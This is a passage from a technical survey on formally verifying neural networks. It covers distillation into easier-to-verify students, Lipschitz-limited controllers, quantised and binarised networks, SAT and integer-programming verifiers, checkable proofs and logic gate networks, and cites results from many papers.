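The first term penalises a low probability for the correct class c at temperature 1. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at temperature T. The weight α balances the two terms. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink roughly as 1/T².

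If the student's logits are 10, 10 and 30, it has not learned the difference between classes 1 and 2. The divergence is 0.0004 at temperature 1 but 0.077 at temperature 10, even before multiplication by T².

Hinton and colleagues tested this kind of imitation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it also learned from the large network's soft targets at temperature 20.

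A student with fewer layers isn't necessarily easier to verify. On a speech task, Ba and Caruana's student with one hidden layer and about 8,000 neurons had an error rate of 21.6%, compared with 21.9% for a network with three hidden layers and about 6,000 neurons. But a student with one hidden layer needed 400,000 neurons to come close to the accuracy of a convolutional network with about 10,000. The slack in a verifier's bounds accumulates over fewer layers in such a student, but the extra neurons may add unstable ReLUs.

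### Changing the design to suit the verifier

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that simplifies a network's design and then trains the new network by distillation. The tool can drop layers, shrink them, or remove the shortcut connections that carry a value past a block of layers. Some verifiers at the time couldn't handle such shortcuts or convolutional layers.

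They tested the tool on DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images, and DroNet, which steers a drone and estimates the chance of a collision. For DAVE-2 they wrote ten specifications, each requiring the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when no pixel value in a test image changes by more than 2. The table gives results from the verifier Neurify. Error is the mean squared difference from the original network's outputs.

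| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Error | Result on ten specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | – | None settled, 5.6 hours each on average |
| Two fully connected layers dropped | 81,405 | 0.003 | All proved, 3.6 times as fast |
| Two convolutional layers dropped | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved |
| Four convolutional layers dropped | 56,621 | 0.008 | All proved, 9.4 times as fast |
| All but one computing layer dropped | 11 | 0.062 | All proved in seconds |

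Removing 1.5% of the neurons was enough to allow proofs for ten verification questions that had been unresolved. Shriver and colleagues wanted an error below 0.01 and an answer to every question within three hours, and three of the 16 redesigned networks met both targets. Each distillation took about 11 hours.

The 11-neuron network shows that proofs about a network can mean little. If the angles are in radians, it typically differs from the original by about 14 degrees. A 161-neuron version had the same error, so both may have learned little more than an average steering angle. A network that always steered straight ahead would meet the specification for every image whose correct angle is within 10 degrees of straight.

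DroNet, with over 475,000 neurons, was harder to verify. Given 24 hours for each of 20 specifications, the verifier Planet settled none on the original network. On a student whose input had been reduced from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10, it settled three, proving one and finding violations of two. Shriver and colleagues used another verifier, ERAN, on a different student and report eight specifications as true and 12 as false. But some of the 12 may only be unproven, because ERAN computed outer bounds on the output, and bounds that are too wide to prove a specification don't show that it is violated.

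### Controllers that react less sharply

A student can have the same design as its teacher and still be easier to verify. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, train students to have a small Lipschitz constant L, here taken over all inputs and not only near one:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for all inputs x and x′.

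Multiplying the sizes of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper bound on L, and training lowers this bound. The test case is a simulated car controlled by a network that takes the car's position and heading and returns a steering command between −1 and 1. The specification requires that from every starting point in a small region, the car reaches a target after 40 steps without hitting anything. Loose bounds at one step enlarge the set of positions that the verifier must consider at the next.

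The verifier ReachNN replaces the network with a polynomial and bounds the error by comparing the two on a grid of points. It uses L to bound the error between those points. With n intervals along each input, this uncertainty is proportional to L/n, so a network with a larger L needs a finer grid. The original network had L = 244.3 and the student had L = 13.1. For the same uncertainty, the original would need about 19 times as many intervals as the student along each of its three inputs, or roughly 6,500 times as many points.

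Fan and colleagues train the student on the teacher's outputs for randomly chosen states, so they don't need the original training data. At each training step, they try to reduce both the imitation error and L. When the two goals conflict, they prioritise reducing the imitation error until it falls below a set limit, then prioritise reducing L.

ReachNN ran for 13 hours on the original network without an answer, because its bounds overlapped an obstacle at step 15. For a student network with a Lipschitz constant L of 100, the bounds did not overlap it until step 34. For a student with L = 13.1, ReachNN proved the whole specification in 78 minutes. Another verifier, Verisig, still failed at step 18 on a student with L = 17.1. In a smaller example, a third tool, Sherlock, took six seconds whether L was 8 or 94. The benefit of a small L therefore depends on how the verifier works.

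*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combined several controllers into one teacher and distilled it into a student network, using altered inputs and a penalty on large weights. For a simulated oscillator, this student had an L of 7.6, compared with 20.5 for a student trained by plain distillation. Computing a set of states from which the system provably never leaves the safe region took 32 minutes for the first student and about 11 hours for the second. In simulations from 500 random starting points, the two students were safe in 98.8% and 98.4% of runs.

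The proof for a three-dimensional system is much narrower. It covers 15 control steps from a box of starting states one four-millionth the size of the full starting region. The verifier crashed after 12 steps on the student trained with plain distillation.

### Teachers for certified training

Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher to recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training. The student has the same design as the teacher, so it is no smaller.

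In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adds a penalty when the values entering the student's last layer differ from the teacher's. The penalty combines the values on an attacked image with interval bounds over all permitted changes to the image. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Images and ε | Teacher | Certified training alone | Certified training with teacher |
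|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.2% / 1.2% | 79.8% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.2% / 0.0% | 54.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.2% / 17.4% | 41.3% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.3% / 0.0% | 26.4% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 14.1% |

Certified training does most to make the small network provable, while imitating the teacher adds one to three points of accuracy and up to about one point of certified accuracy. Each teacher's own certified accuracy was measured on only 500 images.

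These small gains are better supported than most gains from pruning, because De Palma trained six networks for each student setting and reported confidence intervals. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the intervals imply a standard deviation between seeds of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in certified accuracy. Le and Cao found a far larger spread for digit networks with ordinary training, so certified training may be much less sensitive to the seed.

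Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use a simpler loss:

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on x, student on x′) + α·(interval bound on the student's loss).

Here x is the clean image and x′ is an altered version chosen to mislead the student. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, Melis and colleagues' student reached 79.2% accuracy and 65.1% certified accuracy. When they reran De Palma's method, its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower. But De Palma's published certified accuracy is only about half a point below theirs, and the published ordinary accuracy is higher than theirs. Much of the 5.4-point gap may therefore come from the choice of teacher and settings, as Melis and colleagues partly acknowledge.

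### Why the teacher's guarantees don't carry over

Distillation measures agreement only on the examples used, so the two networks can differ anywhere else. Suppose the teacher is

f(x) = |x| + 4ReLU(x − 0.5) − 8ReLU(x − 0.75)

and the student is g(x) = |x|. They agree exactly at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The student never exceeds 1.5 on [−1, 1], but the teacher reaches 1.75 at x = 0.75. A proof for the student would therefore be false of the teacher. With the roles reversed, the teacher would meet the specification and the student would violate it.

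Melis and colleagues observed a similar failure in practice. They trained a student to match a robust CIFAR-10 teacher of the same design, using only clean images. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on clean images (89.9% compared with 88.7%). But under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, its accuracy was 30.7% at ε = 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.4%, and 0.5% at ε = 8/255, compared with 42.5%. When they also trained the student on attacked images, its accuracy was at most about a point below the teacher's, though these tests do not prove that the student is robust.

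High accuracy doesn't show that a student network agrees closely with its teacher. A teacher that is right on 88% of images and a student that is right on 82% could disagree on 6% to 30% of them. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often predict very differently from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. In one of its experiments, adding artificial images to the training set increased agreement but lowered test accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models.

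### If the student goes into the product

None of this affects Fan and colleagues' proof, because the system they verified uses the student as its controller. The ACAS Xu networks have a similar relationship to the lookup table that engineers trained them to imitate.

But a specification rarely covers everything that made the original network acceptable. Fan and colleagues' student turns more gradually than the original and passes closer to an obstacle. It provably avoids a collision in the model used for the proof, but a passenger might prefer more distance, and a real car might need it if the model is slightly wrong. Engineers would also have to repeat road tests with the student, because tests of the original would be weak evidence of the student's behaviour.

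The student may be less robust than the teacher. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, De Palma's teacher classified 73.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and the student 70.7%. The verifier proved the student robust on about 64% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between about 64% and 71%. The teacher's could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. The student therefore has a much better guarantee but not necessarily better resistance to attack, and its ordinary accuracy is nearly seven points lower than the teacher's.

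Deploying the student is a good choice when the specification captures the main danger and the loss of accuracy is tolerable. If the product has to keep the original network, the proof also needs a bound on how much the student's outputs differ from the original's. *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (2024) calculates how many examples distillation needs for the student's guarantee to carry over to the teacher with high probability.

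## Does lower numerical precision make verification easier?

Unlike pruning and distillation, quantisation keeps all of a network's neurons and connections. It stores and computes their values with fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This saves memory and energy and leaves only finitely many inputs to check, but still far too many to try them all. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

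### Integer arithmetic in one neuron

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe the scheme that the software library PyTorch uses. A real number r becomes an integer q, which stands for approximately the same value:

q = round(r/s + z), r ≈ s(q − z).

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents the real number zero. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, usually −128 to 127 for weights and 0 to 255 for the neurons' outputs. Clipping replaces a result outside the range with the nearest value inside it.

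With s = 0.01 and z = 0, a weight of 0.503 becomes 50, which stands for 0.50. Suppose that a neuron has this weight and another of −0.298, and that its inputs are 0.8 and 0.237. The inputs use s = 0.01 and z = 100, and the output uses s = 0.02 and z = 0. The device then computes the output as follows:

1. The weights are 50 and −30, and the inputs are 180 and 124.
2. Subtracting the zero point from the inputs leaves 80 and 24. The weighted sum is 50 × 80 − 30 × 24 = 3,280.
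3. Converting to the output's scale gives 3,280 × 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.02 = 16.4.
4. Rounding gives 16, which lies between 0 and 255 and needs no clipping.

The output 16 stands for 0.32, while the exact answer is about 0.332. Clipping negative values to 0 also implements the ReLU. A weighted sum of 60,000 would give 300, which clips to 255 and so stands for 5.1 instead of 6.

The sum in step 2 doesn't fit into 8 bits. Adding n products of k-bit numbers without overflow takes up to 2k + log₂n + 1 bits, which is 27 bits for a neuron with 784 inputs. Devices usually have 32-bit registers for these sums.

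Engineers can quantise a network after training or account for quantisation during training. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, trained a digit classifier without quantisation and then rounded its weights. On the test images they analysed, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 73.4% with 6 bits. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding so that the weights can adapt to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, used it to train a classifier with the same layers, which reached 97.1% accuracy with 6 bits and 96.9% with 4.

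### Why rounding makes proofs harder

A ReLU has two straight pieces, but the output of an 8-bit neuron is a staircase with up to 256 flat steps. Ordinary networks also round, because they use floating-point arithmetic, but their steps are so small that most verifiers ignore them.

Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU in a real-valued network, it can solve the remaining problem with a single linear program. This isn't enough when the values must be whole numbers, because a linear program also accepts fractional solutions. For example, it would accept q₁ = 2.5, q₂ = 0 as a solution to 2q₁ + 2q₂ = 5, which has no whole-number solution because the left side would be even. The verifier has to split the problem into further cases to rule the fractional solution out.

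Rounding also loosens bounds, and coarser steps loosen them more. In the |x| example, linear bound propagation proved that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. If the device rounds both hidden neurons to steps of size s, and the verifier allows for an error of half a step in either direction at each neuron, the upper bound rises to 1 + s. The true maximum is 1 at every precision, but with 8 bits for the range from 0 to 1, the bound is 1.004. With 2 bits it is 1.33, and with a single bit it is 2, which is too high to prove the specification of 1.5.

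*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) reduces this loss by bounding rounding and clipping together. With one bit, the first neuron outputs 0 up to x = ½ and 1 above it. The best straight-line upper bound on this step function over [−1, 1] is 2(x + 1)/3. The other neuron's is 2(1 − x)/3, so the sum is at most 4/3, which proves the specification again.

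### What the complexity results say

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. A bit-vector formula treats each number as a row of bits and combines rows position by position with AND, OR and NOT. A linear specification instead compares weighted sums of the numbers.

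The proof packs many cases into one very wide number. For the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where x and y are each 0 or 1, the network uses two-bit numbers, with one position for each value of x. One part always outputs 01, which lists the two values of x. Another part passes on its input, which lists a choice of y for each value of x. The formula requires these two outputs to differ at both positions, and the input 10 achieves this, so the statement is true.

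With k "for every" variables, each row needs 2ᵏ bits, which is about a billion for k = 30. The problem description only has to include this width, and the number 2³⁰ takes 31 binary digits to write, so a short problem can describe a very large computation.

Alsmann and colleagues show how the result depends on both the specification and the way the problem gives the bit width:

| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
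|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | NP-complete | – |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full-precision weights, with a separate fixed-point width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

An already quantised network stores every weight at the full bit width, so an input that violates the specification is short compared with the network. A computer can check such an input by running the network, so the verification problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because the construction that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks needs only weights such as 0, ½ and 1, which low-precision arithmetic can represent.

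The proof for linear specifications with a separate width is less convincing. It assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time, but a weight of 1/3 has no finite binary form. At a width of a billion bits, just writing down its rounded value would take about a billion steps.

Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantisation causes the extra difficulty, and that this partly explains why tools for quantised networks are slow. Alsmann and colleagues call such readings a misunderstanding and attribute the difficulty to the richer specification language. But their table shows that the richer language isn't enough by itself, because verifying networks that are already quantised stays NP-complete with bit-vector specifications. The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the specification uses bit-vectors and the width can also be exponentially larger than its written form. Checking the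 local robustness of an 8-bit network involves neither, so the PSPACE result can't explain why that check is slow in practice.

### Solvers for integer networks

Giacobbe and colleagues built the first complete verifier for networks with several bits per value. It translates every multiplication, shift and clip into a bit-vector formula. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a set of values that makes the formula true.

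Lower precision made verification faster in a test on a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The test allowed each pixel to change by at most one or two grey levels. The median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits, roughly doubling with each bit. Verification time also depended on the order in which the formula added a neuron's inputs. When it added them one after another, instead of repeatedly splitting the sum in half, the solver reached the 16-hour limit on every network above 6 bits.

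Henzinger and colleagues used interval arithmetic to find clipping cases that could not occur, and removed them from the formula. On a 6-bit digit classifier with changes of up to four grey levels, their method settled 54 of 97 questions, compared with one for the earlier method. Across all the sizes of change they tried, it settled 318 of 391. Ruling out cases helped much more than trimming each number to the fewest bits it needed. The method settled only 107 questions without interval arithmetic, but still settled 315 without the trimming.

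Zhang and colleagues replaced the SMT solver with integer linear programming, in which all variables are whole numbers. Each neuron gets one 0-or-1 variable for every value it can output, and exactly one of them must be 1. A 6-bit neuron needs up to 64 such variables and a 10-bit neuron up to 1,024, although interval arithmetic removes many of them. On a 6-bit classifier with 100 hidden neurons and changes of up to two grey levels, this method settled 97 of 100 questions within two hours each, while Henzinger and colleagues' tool settled 22.

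They then trained the same design at four precisions. Each cell gives the share of questions settled within two hours and the mean time for those settled:

| Bits | Accuracy | Change of up to 2 levels | Up to 10 levels | Up to 30 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.4% | 100%, 17 s | 65%, 576 s | 100%, 29 s |
| 6 | 97.6% | 97%, 2 s | 28%, 1,107 s | 92%, 222 s |
| 8 | 97.5% | 100%, 0.04 s | 100%, 0.8 s | 62%, 144 s |
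| 10 | 97.4% | 100%, 0.03 s | 100%, 1.1 s | 92%, 32 s |

With a permitted change of 10 grey levels, the 8-bit and 10-bit networks were far easier to verify than the 4-bit and 6-bit ones, the opposite of what Giacobbe and colleagues found. This is probably because the higher-precision networks were more robust. Verification is hardest when the permitted change is close to the largest the network can withstand. Simple bounds are often enough for a proof when the change is much smaller than that, and counterexamples are easy to find when it is much larger. This fits the results for 30 levels, where the 4-bit network became easy and the 8-bit network became the hardest.

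Each setting had only one network, and the random seed can have a large effect, as Le and Cao found for full-precision networks. But two other designs showed the same contrast at 10 levels. Giacobbe and colleagues rounded a single trained network, so their times mostly reflect the growing size of the formula, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a new network at each precision, which could also change its robustness.

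These earlier tools used simplified arithmetic, such as scales restricted to powers of two. Huang and colleagues' tool, EQV, models PyTorch's scheme exactly. For a value v before rounding, it uses an integer variable y with v − ½ < y ≤ v + ½, so it doesn't need a separate variable for every step. It combines three methods:

- **Attack.** The tool searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, treating each rounding step as if it had a slope of 1.
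- **Bound propagation.** It rewrites clipping as two ReLUs, so existing methods for real-valued networks apply, and allows for half a step of rounding error.
- **Integer linear programming.** This settles what remains, using the bounds to remove impossible cases.

The largest network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. With changes of up to four integer steps per pixel and a limit of five minutes, integer programming alone timed out on 97 of 100 images. Adding bound propagation reduced this to 16, and adding the attack reduced it to 15. With 30 minutes per image, EQV proved robustness for 88% of the images and found counterexamples for 1%. With changes of up to eight steps, it proved robustness for only 16% and left 82% undecided.

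Huang and colleagues also verified four smaller networks before and after quantisation. A larger share of questions remained unsettled for the quantised versions, which suggests that 8-bit networks can be harder to verify than their originals. Debbas and colleagues wrote in 2026 that exact methods for quantised networks still scale poorly.

### A proof at one precision can fail at another

Suppose a specification requires an output of at least 0.3, and the exact output is 5/16, or 0.3125. Rounded to one binary digit after the point, the output becomes 0.5 and meets the specification. Rounded to two digits, it becomes 0.25 and fails. With three digits, 5/16 lies halfway between 0.25 and 0.375, so the output meets the specification again if the device rounds up.

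Giacobbe and colleagues found the same effect in their digit classifier. Some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10. They compared the original with its quantised versions on the 244 images for which every verification run finished:

| Bits | Accuracy | Robust | Only the original is robust | Only the quantised version is robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
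| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At least 21 percentage points of the 25% figure are ordinary errors that a test set would reveal, because a misclassified image counts as not robust and the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the images without any attack. At 10 bits, the original and the quantised version disagreed on only two images, one in each direction. The overall share of robust images never fell as precision increased, so the irregular changes affected individual images, not the overall share.

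Giacobbe and colleagues also checked a fairness specification. They trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100, then checked two copies of it together to find the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differed only in gender. This difference was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at 9 and 10. The mean prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

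*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) also reports that some specifications switched irregularly between holding and failing as the number of bits changed. The paper suggests that the networks barely met or barely violated these specifications, so a small rounding difference could reverse the result. A specification that holds with a wide margin is less likely to fail after quantisation, but guaranteeing that it still holds requires a proven bound on how far rounding can move the output.

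## What is gained when every value is a single bit?

Quantisation reaches its limit at one bit per value. In a binarised neural network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1 (−1 or 1 in some designs). *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites savings of up to 32 times in memory and 58 times in computing time. One-bit values also turn verification into a Boolean logic problem, which suits SAT solvers. These programs decide whether a Boolean formula can be true.

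### From a neuron to a formula

A binarised neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs 1 exactly when

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0.

With weights 1, −1 and 1 and b = −1, the condition is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1. Since "not x₂" equals 1 − x₂, adding 1 to both sides gives

x₁ + (not x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2.

The neuron's output, x₄, is true exactly when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true. A condition on how many statements in a list are true is called a cardinality constraint.

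Most SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are statements joined by "or". If x₄ is true, at most one of the three statements is false, so every pair must contain a true one:

- not x₄ or x₁ or not x₂
- not x₄ or x₁ or x₃
- not x₄ or not x₂ or x₃

If x₄ is false, at most one statement is true, so every pair must contain a false one:

- x₄ or not x₁ or x₂
- x₄ or not x₁ or not x₃
- x₄ or x₂ or not x₃

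These six clauses describe the neuron completely, but a neuron with more inputs can need far more clauses. A neuron that needs k of n statements to be true takes as many clauses as there are ways to choose k items from n + 1. That is 6 for n = 3 and k = 2, but 352,716 for n = 20 and k = 10, and about 2 × 10²⁹ for n = 100 and k = 50.

Extra variables make the formula much shorter. A sequential counter, for example, adds variables that record whether at least j of the first i statements are true. It needs roughly n × k of these variables, or about 5,000 for the neuron with 100 inputs. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that the formula for a network with only a few hundred neurons can still have millions of variables and clauses.

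Some solvers avoid this growth by handling the counting constraint directly. A SAT solver sets one variable at a time and works out what follows from each choice. For each neuron, it only has to track the number of true statements t and the number of undecided ones u:

- If t ≥ k, the output is true.
- If t + u < k, the output is false.
- If the output is true and t + u = k, every undecided statement must be true.
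- If the output is false and t = k − 1, every undecided statement must be false.

In the example, suppose the solver has set x₄ to true and x₁ to false. Then t = 0 and u = 2, so both remaining statements must be true, which means x₂ is false and x₃ is true. Jia and Rinard added such rules to an existing solver and made it over 100 times faster on binarised networks (*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, 2020).

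### Speed and accuracy of binarised networks

Jia and Rinard also trained their binarised networks to suit the solver. Verification was 338 to 2,440 times faster than in published results for a MILP-based verifier on real-valued networks with the same layers. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and mean time per image for the smaller of two designs.

| Images and ε | Real-valued | Binarised |
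|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.7% / 94.3%, 5.5 s | 97.4% / 89.3%, 0.016 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.3% / 80.7%, 7.1 s | 94.3% / 66.4%, 0.015 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 61.1% / 45.9%, 66 s | 46.6% / 26.1%, 0.027 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.5% / 20.3%, 61 s | 37.8% / 18.9%, 0.033 s |

Jia and Rinard call the certified accuracy comparable in most cases, but on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 the binarised network scored 14.5 points lower than the real-valued network in ordinary accuracy and 19.8 points lower in certified accuracy. With the larger design, the binarised network had the higher certified accuracy in two cases. On digits with ε = 0.3, it reached 77.6%, compared with 59.6% for the real-valued network, whose verifier timed out on 24.1% of the images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it reached 22.6%, compared with 19.8% for the real-valued network, but timeouts on 5.4% of the images could account for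 that gap.

The speed-up is also measured against an older verifier, using timings taken from another paper. Real-valued networks have improved since then. De Palma's students reached certified accuracies of 64.4% and 35.1% on CIFAR-10 at the two values of ε, while the best binarised networks here reached 30.5% and 22.6%.

Much of the speed came from training. One important factor was how evenly the zero weights were spread across layers. A common method sets all weights near zero to zero. On a digit classifier, this removed 81% of the weights overall but only 16% in the first layer, and the solver took an average of 756 seconds per image. Jia and Rinard instead gave each weight a trainable switch that could turn it off. This removed 84% of the weights overall and at least 83% in every layer, and the average time fell to 0.002 seconds. Accuracy was almost the same (97.4% compared with 97.6%).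 An even spread matters because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each weight it keeps appears in many constraints.

They also penalised high thresholds. A neuron that needs only 3 true statements out of 200 is easier to predict than one that needs 100, because the solver can often determine its output early. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the mildest penalty cut the mean threshold from 124 to 3 and the mean solving time from 206 seconds to 0.01 seconds. But ordinary accuracy fell from 53.9% to 40.8%, so verification became faster partly because the network had become simpler.

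Verification is also easier because the input is coarse. For robust training, Jia and Rinard round pixel values to steps of 2ε. A pixel that changes by up to ε can then usually take only two values after rounding, so one Boolean variable can represent it.

SAT encodings don't easily cover networks that binarise only some layers. For these, Amir and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks. It treats each binarised neuron much like an unstable ReLU, with two cases in which a negative input gives −1 and a non-negative input gives 1.

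### Proofs that a second program can check

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, as the competition results showed. A SAT solver can guard against this by producing a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. Solvers that handle counting constraints directly had no proof format for steps that use those constraints until Yang and colleagues supplied one.

Suppose that the example neuron has x₄ false and x₁ true, and that another clause requires "not x₁ or x₃". The proof that this is impossible takes three steps:

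1. Since x₄ is false, at most one of the three statements is true. This gives the new clause "not x₁ or not x₃".
2. Since x₁ is true, the new clause makes x₃ false.
3. The clause "not x₁ or x₃" makes x₃ true, which is a contradiction.

The checker only has to count the statements in step 1 again and follow the other two steps. It also has a formal proof of correctness, down to the machine code. While developing the system, Yang and colleagues ran their benchmarks through the checker and found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

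The benchmark had 960 questions about whether flipping a few input bits could change a network's answer. In 125 cases it could not. Only these needed a proof, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. With a limit of 500 seconds for each program, the new system produced and checked proofs for 124 of the 125 (99%). The best earlier combination did so for 77 (62%). Another solver settled 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 of those proofs in time.

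Yang and colleagues also estimated how many of the allowed inputs change the answer, which is more informative when a few counterexamples are almost unavoidable. Their method adds random constraints that each cut the number of solutions roughly in half. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ. The system produced checked estimates for 827 of the 960 questions (86%), compared with 41 (4%) for the earlier method. The checker confirms that the program carried out the method correctly, but the estimate is still approximate. With the settings used, it has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

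### Networks made of logic gates

Binarised neurons still add up many inputs. A logic gate network avoids these sums because each of its neurons is a gate with two inputs. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 gate types. Two are constant, four copy or negate one input, and the other ten, such as AND, OR and XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1), depend on both.

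Training by gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so each gate starts as a mixture of all 16 types. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, give the standard formula:

f(a, b) = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ(a, b), with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Here the inputs a and b can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the 16 scores zᵢ. Each gᵢ is a smooth version of a gate, such as ab for AND, a + b − ab for OR and a + b − 2ab for XOR. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable type, which gives an ordinary digital circuit called the hardened circuit. In the standard design, the wiring is random and fixed. The output bits form one group per class, and the circuit predicts the class whose group has the most ones.

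Hardening can change the output. For a gate that is 70% AND, 20% OR and 10% XOR, the inputs 1 and 0 give 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 during training, but the hardened AND gate gives 0. Such differences can build up across layers. Some newer methods therefore use the hardened gates to compute outputs during training and the smooth mixture only to compute gradients.

Logic gates are easy to translate into clauses for a SAT solver. Each gate needs at most four clauses, one for each combination of its inputs, so a circuit with 900 gates needs at most 3,600. Only the final count of ones needs a cardinality constraint.

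### Specifications that cover every pair of inputs

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the simplicity of single-bit values to check fairness and robustness across the whole input space, rather than near individual test inputs. Their fairness specification covers every pair of possible people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. If the network classifies one person with confidence above a threshold κ, it must put the other in the same class. Confidence is the fraction of the ones in the output that belong to the winning class. The robustness specification applies the same rule to pairs of inputs that differ slightly in their numerical features. A solver searches two copies of the circuit for a pair that breaks the rule.

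The circuits had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, with five random seeds per size. They classified people in five datasets on credit, income, law school and criminal justice. For each circuit, Kresse and colleagues repeatedly narrowed the range of κ to find the lowest confidence at which the specification held, with a limit of eight hours.

The fairness checks for gender and ethnicity finished for every circuit on four of the datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, they finished with up to 100 gates per layer but almost always timed out above that. German Credit has the fewest people (1,000) but the most features (16), which fits Kresse and colleagues' view that the size of the input encoding affects difficulty. Enlarging the output layer, which feeds the final count, also made verification much slower, while enlarging the other layers had little effect.

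Some of the robustness guarantees cover no inputs. Kresse and colleagues checked for this and found that when the numerical features of the Adult income dataset could differ by four or five steps, no input reached the confidence required for the guarantee to apply.

The experiments show that small logic circuits are practical to verify, but not how much easier they are to verify than ordinary networks. Kresse and colleagues left out a direct comparison with one earlier method because they couldn't reproduce its running times. An earlier study found no fairness proofs for real-valued networks, but it used a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, which makes the specification harder to meet.

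### Larger circuits and faster chips

More gates don't always make a circuit more accurate. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained randomly wired circuits on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 57.0% with 512,000 gates in four layers and 55.7% with 10.24 million gates in 80 layers. In deep, randomly wired circuits, each early gate affects nearly every output, so the training signals from different outputs weaken or cancel each other. Connecting each gate instead to one gate in the previous layer and directly to one bit of the image made accuracy rise with depth, but only from 57.3% to 59.6%.

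In one 100-layer circuit, 88.4% of the gates only copied a bit from the layer before. A SAT encoding can leave these gates out, so a circuit can be much easier to verify than one would expect from its gate count. Extra width can be wasted too. Park and colleagues found that wider circuits contained more near-duplicate groups of gates and that accuracy levelled off.

Choosing the connections during training greatly reduces the number of gates needed. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports 98.45% accuracy on handwritten digits with 8,000 gates. A circuit with fixed random wiring had needed 384,000 for similar accuracy. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports 98.92% with 16,000 gates.

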